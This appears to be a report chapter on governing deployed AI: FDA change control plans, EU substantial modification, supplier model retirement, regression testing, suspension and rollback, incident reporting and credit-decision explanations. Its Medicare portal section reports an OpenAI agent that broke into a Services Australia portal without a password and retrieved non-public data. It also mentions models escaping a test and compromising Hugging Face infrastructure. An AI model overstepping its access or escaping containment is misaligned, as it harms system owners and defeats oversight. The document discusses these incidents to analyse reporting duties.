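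According to *AEGIS*, makers of medical devices generally lock their models once the devices are on the market, so the software doesn't learn from new patients. A significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the median review in 2024 took 162 days. At that rate, a maker that retrained its model twice a year could spend most of the year waiting for FDA decisions if each update needed a new submission.

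In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device application, describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three parts for a plan as the previous edition (2024), which explains each part in detail.

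The maker first describes the changes it plans to make. The FDA wants these to be few, specific and testable, such as retraining for better accuracy, adding compatible scanners, or improving results for a particular group of patients. They must not alter the device's intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to make changes, whether the software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same ones.

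The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks for the evaluation. The developers must not have access to the test data. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original catches small losses that add up over several updates. If the test only required each update to be no more than 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% and each would still pass.

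The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

If a change fails its tests, the maker records the failure and doesn't make the change. It may test again only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Although the guidance isn't binding, a maker that departs from its authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product. Changes to the plan itself usually need a new submission.

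### An allowed update and a refused one

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a tool that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the maker retrain the tool to catch more misplaced tubes and extend it to work with more X-ray machines. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the maker tests the retrained version on 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones.

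| Measure | Original | Retrained | Pass mark in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes caught | 85% | 91% (95% confidence interval 88–94%) | Whole interval above 87% | Pass |
| Correct tubes wrongly flagged | 10% | 10.5% (increase of at most 2.4 points, allowing for chance) | Increase of less than 3 points | Pass |

The maker updates the instructions, informs the hospitals and releases the new version without a submission. It also tests the tool on images from a portable X-ray machine, but the tool catches only 82% of misplaced tubes in those images. That falls short of the equal performance the plan requires, so the maker can't add this machine.

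The maker then retrains the tool on the same images to detect a collapsed lung as well. In the FDA's example, the new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker must apply again because the plan didn't mention it. Without a new application, the FDA wouldn't have checked how the maker established which patients had a collapsed lung, or whether radiologists could tell the two kinds of flag apart.

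A planned change can also need a new submission if the maker doesn't follow the protocol. In another FDA example, the maker of ventilator software must apply again for a change listed in its plan because it has to use a different standard for correct answers from the one in the plan.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung disease, was updated under a plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

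### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use these plans. Three published counts disagree, but in each, at least five in six devices had no plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found 28 among 168 devices for 2024 alone, and the consultancy Innolitics counted 30 among the 295 cleared in 2025. The last two counts add up to 58, more than Dabek and colleagues found over three years. The researchers may have used different lists of devices or different definitions of a plan.

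Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found a list of the changes in about 90% of the plans, a protocol in 83%, an explanation of how the maker would notify users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. These figures describe what makers report publicly, so the FDA may have seen more, but hospitals have only the public version.

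Of the plans that covered notification, 70% provided for changes to the labelling or instructions, while only 33% provided for a message in the software and 30% for writing to users directly. A radiologist who has used a tool for two years is unlikely to reread its instructions, so the hospital should have someone check for updates and tell staff about them.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers remain unidentified. One may be that a maker must predict its changes before seeing the device in wide use, which is especially hard for generative products. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's 2026 discussion paper suggests that makers could repeat benchmark tests after changing a generative product. If a language model acting as a judge selected the change, the article recommends that the maker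 have clinicians evaluate it independently.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change that the provider defined in advance and included in the technical documentation doesn't count as substantial.

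The exception resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. A provider could write "periodic retraining on new data", while the FDA would expect the source of the data, the tests and the pass marks. EU medical device law has no direct equivalent of this exception, so a device maker has to assess the same update under two sets of rules.

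A bank or hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so deployers need to know what counts as a substantial modification. The invented bank could make several changes to its credit score or other software once the duties apply.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Raises the passing score, which the instructions leave to the bank | The bank remains a deployer |
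| Retrains the score on its own borrowers without the software firm | The bank probably becomes the provider |
| Uses the unchanged consumer-loan score for mortgages | Unclear, but the bank breaks its duty to follow the instructions |
| Writes a prompt that makes a document-filing tool grade loan applicants | The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

The mortgage example is unclear because the definition refers to a change to the system, and the bank has changed the use but not the software. Writing the prompt is the easiest mistake to make, since an employee could do it in ten minutes without realising that the bank would take on the provider's duties. The bank should therefore control who can edit prompts as strictly as who can edit code.

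Local retraining may alter liability and require new validation outside the EU too, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*. Yet it often improves accuracy, and Epic assumes as much when it advises training its sepsis model on each hospital's own patients. A hospital that wants to retrain a model should first agree with the provider who will test the result and who is responsible for it.

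### When the supplier changes the model

When a supplier replaces or withdraws a general-purpose model, the change affects every tool built on it.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app on the day it launched GPT-5. After complaints, it restored the model for paying users within days. Firms whose tools used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept access throughout. A bank whose staff work in a consumer app therefore has less protection from sudden changes than one that buys access to a named version.

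Using a fixed version of a model gives an organisation time before it has to change models, but that version will eventually be withdrawn. Suppose a hospital learns that the model behind its discharge letters will be withdrawn in 60 days. It needs two weeks for automated tests, four for doctors to grade letters from the replacement, three to rewrite the prompt and test again, and two for a trial on one ward. These steps take 77 days, so the hospital needs a longer notice period or a second model it has already tested.

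The gap could be much larger for a regulated device. An authorised plan doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement" (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*). If a maker has to submit the new model to the FDA and waits the median 162 days, it would have no authorised product for more than three months after a 60-day notice period ends.

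Staying on an old version also has drawbacks. The old version may have security flaws, lose accuracy through drift or be worse than its replacement. The bank should set a date to reconsider each fixed version instead of waiting for the supplier to withdraw it.

### Regression tests

A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same cases to check whether anything that used to work no longer does. Suppose the bank's tool summarises applicants' bank statements, and staff have verified correct summaries for 500 statements.

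| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 455 | 15 | 470 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 475 | 25 | 500 |

The update corrects 20 errors and introduces 15, which raises accuracy from 94% to 95%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The bank learns more by reading the 15 statements with new errors. If 12 of them belong to self-employed applicants, the update would harm people like Marta while slightly improving average accuracy. The bank could then keep the old version for those applicants until it has fixed the problem.

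Because a generative model's answers to the same case can vary, the bank should run each case several times with both versions. It should also add new cases regularly and withhold some from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the model to pass.

### Contract terms, and what to do without them

A contract can require the supplier to:

- keep a named version available for a set period;
- give notice before it changes or withdraws that version;
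- run the old and new versions side by side while the customer tests;
- describe what changed, including changes by its own suppliers;
- return the customer's data and logs when the contract ends.

EU banks have legal backing for some of this. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must include notice periods and a transition period on exit. A supplier that refuses these terms can't lawfully provide such technology to the bank. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical information to firms that build on those models, but not to keep an old model running.

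A small hospital that can't get these terms could buy through a group of hospitals or from an intermediary that guarantees a fixed version. It could also download and run an open-weight model, whose files no supplier can then withdraw, but it would have to provide the hardware, fix security problems and do all the testing itself.

If none of this is possible, the hospital can switch the tool off when its answers to daily test questions change. This detects an update only after it has happened, and only if the questions cover what changed. That may be acceptable for a tool that drafts letters a doctor reads carefully. A tool whose supplier can change it without notice shouldn't decide anyone's treatment or benefits by itself.

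### Deciding in advance when to stop

An organisation should write its criteria for suspending a system before it starts using it. Once a fault appears, the managers who decide may have promised savings or defended the purchase, and they can usually find a reason to wait another month. The bank might adopt these rules for its credit score:

| What the bank finds | What it does | When it can resume |
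|---|---|---|
| Self-employed people with low scores repay as often as salaried people who pass | Stops using the score for self-employed applicants | A corrected version passes validation for them |
| Errors increase after an update | Returns to the previous version | The update passes a new regression test |
| The previous version has the same fault | Suspends the score completely | Validators approve a corrected version |
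| Nobody can establish which version is running | Suspends the score completely | The firm confirms the version and the bank tests it |
| The firm ends support | Retires the score | Never |

Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. A manager on duty can suspend the score on a reasonable suspicion, as with an agent's emergency stop, but someone independent should approve before it is used again. Otherwise the lending department could switch it back on as soon as applications pile up.

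Staff can often cope with only a partial suspension. Suppose the bank gets 100 applications a day, 20 of them from self-employed people. An officer needs 30 minutes to assess a file without the score and spends 5 minutes on one with a failing score. The officers have a combined 15 hours a day for this work.

| | Hours needed per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use: 45 failing scores | 3.75 | Time to spare |
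| No score for self-employed applicants: 20 full assessments and 36 failing scores | 13 | The officers can cope |
| No score for anyone: 100 full assessments | 50 | 70 applications a day go unanswered |

After a week of complete suspension, 350 people would be waiting. The bank could borrow staff from other branches or stop taking new applications, but it should have chosen one of these before the fault appeared.

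The calculation also assumes that officers still know how to assess a file without a score. Anyone hired after the bank introduced scores may never have done so. The Polish colonoscopy study gives hospitals some reason to worry about the same problem among their doctors. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends that institutions define their downtime procedures. When staff rehearse these procedures, managers should measure errors as well as speed.

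### Returning to an earlier version

Going back to the previous version is usually faster than repairing the new one, but it only works if the organisation has kept every part of the previous version. Combining the old model with a new threshold, for example, creates a third version that nobody has tested. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance system for clinical AI, addresses this with a registry of components that includes change logs and a way to restore each earlier release.

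A hospital may have changed its own systems since it last used the old version of a model. If its laboratory started reporting a result in different units, the old version could misread every value. The hospital should therefore test the old version on recent cases before relying on it again. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, or the update fixed a serious security flaw, the hospital may have no safe version to return to and would then need its manual procedure.

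The FDA's 2024 guidance includes rollback among the questions makers should consider for their plans. Another question is whether a maker will rerun past patients' data on an updated model and tell those patients if the new result differs in a way that matters clinically. A patient whose scan the old version misread may still be untreated after the model is corrected.

### Retirement and past decisions

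An organisation may retire a system because it failed, the supplier withdrew it or something better is available. Before switching it off, staff should find out what else uses its output. For example, a bank's marketing department might be using credit scores from the old system to decide who gets a letter about a new loan.

Organisations need to keep records after they retire a system. Under the AI Act, a provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but deployers generally have to keep logs for only six months. Marta might complain after a year, when the bank may no longer have the logs. If the model ran on a supplier's servers, the bank can't rerun her application either, so it should save the inputs, the score, the model version and the officer's reasons for as long as she could challenge the decision. Data protection law limits how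 long it can keep personal data beyond that.

Rechecking an automated system's decisions can become a large task, as it did at Michigan's unemployment agency. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared claimants' records with information from employers and could decide by itself that someone had committed fraud. It mostly followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. Claimants judged to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits and penalties of up to four times the amount. Many never saw the questionnaires that the system sent to online accounts they no longer used.

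The agency stopped these automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 but kept using MiDAS for other work. It then reviewed the fraud findings from the previous 22 months, finishing in 2017.

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 people had been wrongly found to have committed fraud, and the state refunded roughly $21 million. If the agency had rechecked only the fully automated decisions, it would have missed almost 10,000 of these people. The difference between the two rates doesn't show how much the staff helped, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases from those decided automatically.

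Stopping the automatic decisions protected new claimants, but the state had already taken tax refunds and wages from others, some of whom waited years to get their money back. An agency that suspends a system for a serious fault should therefore stop collecting on the system's past decisions the same day, and recheck them while collection is on hold.

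## Incident reporting and investigation

An organisation that finds a serious fault in an AI system can stop using it and recheck its own past decisions, but other organisations may still be running the same version. If it reports the incident to the provider and the supervisor, they can warn the system's other users. Someone must first notice the fault and realise that it is reportable.

### A fault that is hard to notice

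In a hypothetical case, software in a hospital's emergency department uses nurses' intake notes to rank arriving patients by urgency. It initially misses 10% of urgent cases in every group of patients. On 1 March, an update makes it underrate the urgency of patients who speak through an interpreter, because their notes are shorter, and it now misses 30% of urgent cases in this group.

| Per month | Urgent cases | Missed before | Missed after |
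|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an interpreter | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 570 | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 600 | 60 | 66 |

The hospital's monthly total of missed cases rises by 6, which looks normal because chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 7. Among patients with an interpreter, the tool misses 27 cases in three months instead of the expected 9, which would almost never happen by chance. But the hospital checks accuracy by group only every six months. In early June a nurse mentions that these patients seem to wait too long, and an analyst counts their cases separately. By then one of the 27 patients has died of sepsis and four have needed longer hospital stays.

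Even the analyst can't tell which of the 27 missed patients the update harmed. The old version would have missed about 9 of them anyway, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the update caused any given miss.

### What counts as reportable, and how soon

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority that checks products on sale in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

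- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The 2026 amendment postponed Article 73, along with the other high-risk duties, to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the postponement. Some copies of Article 73 still show its original starting date, 2 August 2026.

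The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) treats a misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy as a possible incident. It also counts indirect harm, such as a doctor choosing the wrong treatment because software misread a scan. A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale. Marta's refusal alone would not qualify, but a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods would.

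In the US, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. They must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to.

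US banks have the shortest deadline, with 36 hours to report a serious computer incident to their regulator. Regulators have promised to tell banks about data breaches at their own agencies within 72 hours, but only in an unenforceable memo (Pape 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

| | AI Act, Article 73 | US medical devices | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider | The maker; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | The bank |
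| Who receives the report | A national authority | The FDA; hospitals report injuries to the maker | The bank's federal regulator |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 30 days for makers; 10 working days for hospitals | 36 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a breach affecting people in several EU countries | 5 working days if the maker must act to prevent substantial harm | None |
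| What starts the clock | Awareness of the incident | Awareness of the event | The bank's conclusion that the incident is serious enough |

Under Article 73, a provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must tell the Commission about the incident immediately. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

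### The triage fault under each set of rules

Emergency triage is a listed high-risk use in the EU, but the hypothetical tool is probably also a medical device. For such devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers deaths and injuries. Device law also requires makers to report a significant increase in less serious incidents, which suits a fault like this one, but the maker can't detect the increase without the hospital's data.

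The hospital could argue that the tool discriminated against people of foreign origin. Under the draft guidance, it is doubtful whether 18 extra missed patients in one hospital amount to a large-scale breach. If 200 similar hospitals had installed the same update, the total would be 3,600 extra missed patients, but each hospital would see only its own.

Proving the cause is also difficult. The test in the draft guidance is whether the harm would probably not have occurred without the fault. The triage update meets this test because it caused two-thirds of the misses. If it had raised the miss rate from 10% to 15%, it would have caused only a third of them. The hospital could then say of each missed patient that the update probably wasn't the cause, even though it had harmed some of them.

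In the US, the hospital would have to report the death once it had information suggesting that the tool might have contributed. In April the doctors knew only that a very ill patient had died of sepsis. The software had shown no error message, so they had no reason to suspect it until the analyst's count in June. If the tool fell outside the FDA's authority, as some software that advises clinicians does, the hospital would not have to file a device report.

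The banking rule doesn't apply to hospitals, and it probably wouldn't cover a similar fault at a bank. It covers incidents that seriously disrupt a bank's operations or its service to customers. A fraud filter could wrongly block one small group of customers for three months while every computer ran normally.

The triage fault therefore falls outside all three sets of rules from March to June, because the deadlines start when someone becomes aware of an incident and nobody yet knows there is one.

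### Why there are so few reports

Staff who treat one patient at a time rarely see a pattern across hundreds. A patient who waits four hours doesn't know that the software ranked her too low, or that someone with the same symptoms and a longer note went ahead of her, so she may complain about the wait but has no reason to report the software.

Clinicians are well placed to notice problems, but they file few reports. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* cites US figures in which health facilities account for about 0.5% of device reports and voluntary reporters for about 0.7%. It suggests that unclear procedures and ignorance of the requirements are among the reasons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that people also often stay silent because they expect retaliation or damage to their reputation.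 Hospitals may worry about having to pay compensation too.

The FDA's adverse event database contains few useful reports about AI. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but that figure can't be right, because the paper's own breakdown attributes only 82% to the four largest product categories.

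About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Two described deaths, but neither linked the death to the device. Many lacked basic information, and such gaps were more common than in medical device reports in general.

| Missing from the report | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
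| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing locations matter a lot for AI because a tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Babic and colleagues also argue that drift, bias against a group and poor performance in a new population don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction. The triage tool, for example, ran exactly as its new version was designed to.

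Other counts cover different sets of devices but also find reports for only a small minority. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 events for 36 of 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out that the device naming system has no codes for AI, which can make the relevant reports hard to find.

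Data on recalls weaken the case that few reports mean the devices are safe. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Only 52 had reports in the FDA's database. Makers had recalled 43 devices, and 22 of these appeared neither in that database nor among safety notices from 18 European countries. Some makers may have found the fault themselves before it hurt anyone, which is how monitoring should work. But a hospital that relied on public reports would have had no warning about those 22 devices.

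### A study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used news coverage to study what happens when AI systems fail. It started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Limiting these to incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases outside its topic left 480. The study then used software to search the news reports for words suggesting that someone had carried out the duties in the AI Act, EU data protection law or a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk.

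In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Among the incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to the authorities. Organisations were better at reacting. In 57.5% of all incidents, someone recalled, suspended or withdrew the system, usually after the harm had occurred.

These figures don't show how often organisations broke the law. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. A journalist may also leave out a report to a regulator, or not know about it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that public records can miss what an organisation did, and they leave comparing their automated coding with experts' judgements to future work.

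Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Of these, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders discovered. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers judged whether monitoring existed partly by how the incident came to light. Organisations also fix many faults that never become public, so the true share of faults they find themselves is probably higher than 5%. The study is more useful as evidence that the public mostly learns about AI failures from journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits.

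### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information.

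| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Until OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. to an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw it a day and a half later during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay.

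None of the three sets of rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Article 73 covers high-risk systems and requires reports to authorities in the EU. The AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but to the EU's AI Office rather than to the organisation that suffered the breach. Australia's data breach law applies mainly to organisations that hold personal information, which here would be Services Australia. OpenAI was both provider and deployer, and Services Australia wasn't its customer.

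If OpenAI had been required to report the breach to Australia within 15 days of finding it, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before it actually reported. A 36-hour limit would have moved the deadline to about 14 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, because both time limits start only when someone knows about the incident. Such limits can even give a company a reason not to look for incidents. A useful reporting rule would therefore also require companies to review their agents' logs promptly, at least when the agents can reach the internet.

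The government would have needed its own duties. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, but nobody there was watching the inbox overnight. The agency could have given outside companies an urgent contact and set a deadline for alerting the rest of the government.

OpenAI did tell the AI Office about a different incident in July, when its models escaped from a test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider that incident reportable under the AI Act but warn that future ones may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

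### Logs and the investigation

OpenAI's security team found the breach weeks later while reviewing billions of past runs. It could do so because the company had stored records of what its agents did.

High-risk systems under the AI Act must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must both keep these logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. In the triage case, the hospital could delete the 1 March logs at the start of September. US device makers must keep their files on reportable events for at least two years, but these files don't necessarily include a hospital's routine logs.

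| Missing record | What an investigator can't establish |
|---|---|
| The software version | Whether the misses began with the update |
| The notes as the tool received them | Whether the tool overlooked a symptom or a nurse added it later |
| The ranking, and any change by staff | Whether the tool or a person made the patient wait |
| The need for an interpreter | Whether the missed patients had anything in common |

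The last record is the easiest to leave out, because a hospital has good privacy reasons to keep personal details out of technical logs. The hospital could instead log a case number and use it to look up the details in the patient's file when it investigates an incident.

Rerunning the case is a poor substitute for a log, especially when the system is an agent, because the websites and databases it used will have changed.

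Under Article 73, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It knows the system best, but it also has an interest in blaming the hospital's notes. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, which limits one way of hiding a fault. The draft guidance lists updating the software, changing log files and overwriting training data as examples. The hospital can still switch the tool off at once, but someone should copy the model, settings and logs before anyone repairs it.

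A more independent body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates air accidents in the US. It can't make rules for airlines or punish them. Wei and Heim report that companies are more willing to take part in its investigations for this reason, and because they gain access to the findings.

### Confidential reports or compulsory ones

US aviation also has a confidential system for reporting mistakes and hazards, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude, for example, can report what happened. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. With some exceptions, such as crimes and accidents, the FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot.

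The system has received over two million reports since 1975, some with information that no other source provided. Such reports are valuable because serious harm is rare. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A rule that covers only deaths and serious injuries would exclude most of the incidents people could learn from.

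But a confidential system needs people to take part. US railways copied the aviation model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since these companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no trade unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

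There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. In research that Wei and Heim cite, US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints about identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there exploited the exemption by not reporting breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in the states that closed this loophole. A duty to report AI incidents would need to define them just as precisely. The term "serious harm" leaves unclear whether companies must report a fault that harms many patients slightly.

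A single reporting system can rarely serve both enforcement and learning, because people won't describe their mistakes freely to an authority that may fine them. Two systems would probably work better. Providers and deployers would have to report deaths, serious injuries and any large gap in accuracy between groups to a supervisor, while staff could report near misses and suspicions to a separate body that has no power to punish them.

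With that second system, the emergency department nurse could have reported in April that patients with interpreters were waiting too long, without having to show that the software was at fault. One such report would prove little, but similar reports from ten hospitals with the same tool would give the provider a reason to check its March update.

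## Explanations, appeals and responsibility for harm

An incident report can lead to a repair, but it does not help the people a system has already harmed. They need to find out that the system played a part in their case, learn the reasons for the decision, have someone reconsider it and obtain a remedy.

It is often hard to find out whether a person or a program refused a request, because the letter looks the same either way. A Nebraska law that Mondaq describes requires firms that review care requests for insurers to disclose their use of AI to each enrollee. This helps only if the notice concerns the person's own case, because patients will soon ignore the words "we may use AI" if they appear in every letter.

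### What makes a reason usable

A usable reason is specific and true, and the person can act on it. Marta can't act on "Your score was too low", but if the bank tells her "Your income varied by more than 40% from month to month last year", she can check the figure, send records showing that her takings recover every March, or try a lender that knows seasonal businesses. A specific reason can also reveal discrimination, for example if the bank lowered her score because of her neighbourhood.

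To find the reasons, the bank has to compare Marta with other applicants. Suppose she had applied to an American bank that used the same score, and that the score adds up points for five factors. The official commentary on US credit rules would allow the bank to compare her with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants, or to use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

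| Factor | Marta's points | Average for those who just passed | Gap | Average for all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 70 | 110 | −40 | 120 | −50 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 115 | −25 | 118 | −28 |
| Savings | 100 | 105 | −5 | 140 | −40 |
| Existing debts | 150 | 145 | +5 | 132 | +18 |
| Past repayments | 130 | 130 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| Total | 540 | 605 | −65 | 640 | −100 |

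Irregular income is the main reason under both methods. The second reason is her short credit history under the first method and her low savings under the second. The methods differ here because people who just pass have only slightly more savings than she does. A bank that gives two reasons could lawfully give her either of these as the second.

Neither method shows her what would be enough to get the loan. If her income became as regular as that of people who just passed, she would gain 40 points and still fail with 580.

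Machine-learning models add a further difficulty because they may not score each factor separately. Suppose a model deducts 60 points only from applicants who have both irregular income and low savings. Correcting either one would remove the whole deduction, so a method that changes one factor at a time attributes 60 points to each. Shapley values, another common method, average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added, and attribute 30 points to each. Both calculations are correct, but a third factor worth 45 points would rank last under the first method and first under Shapley values.

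### What US credit law requires

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that someone failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, though according to the rule's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender refers an application to an officer because of its score and the officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

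The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their algorithm is. Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* adds that this duty applied even when another firm supplied the model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, published in the official register (2024), warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it didn't reflect the real one.

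The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. Industry lawyers had objected to the second from the start. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that it created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it. But the statute and Regulation B remain in force, with no exemption for AI. A lender that tells Marta her income is too low, when the model penalised her for its irregularity, still hasn't given the real reason. The withdrawal mainly makes a federal regulator less likely to object.

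### Rights about automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this protection more useful to borrowers.

In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would owe the borrower no explanation, and the bank often couldn't give one. If the invented software firm calculates Marta's score on its own servers and the officers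 nearly always follow it, the firm may owe her an explanation too.

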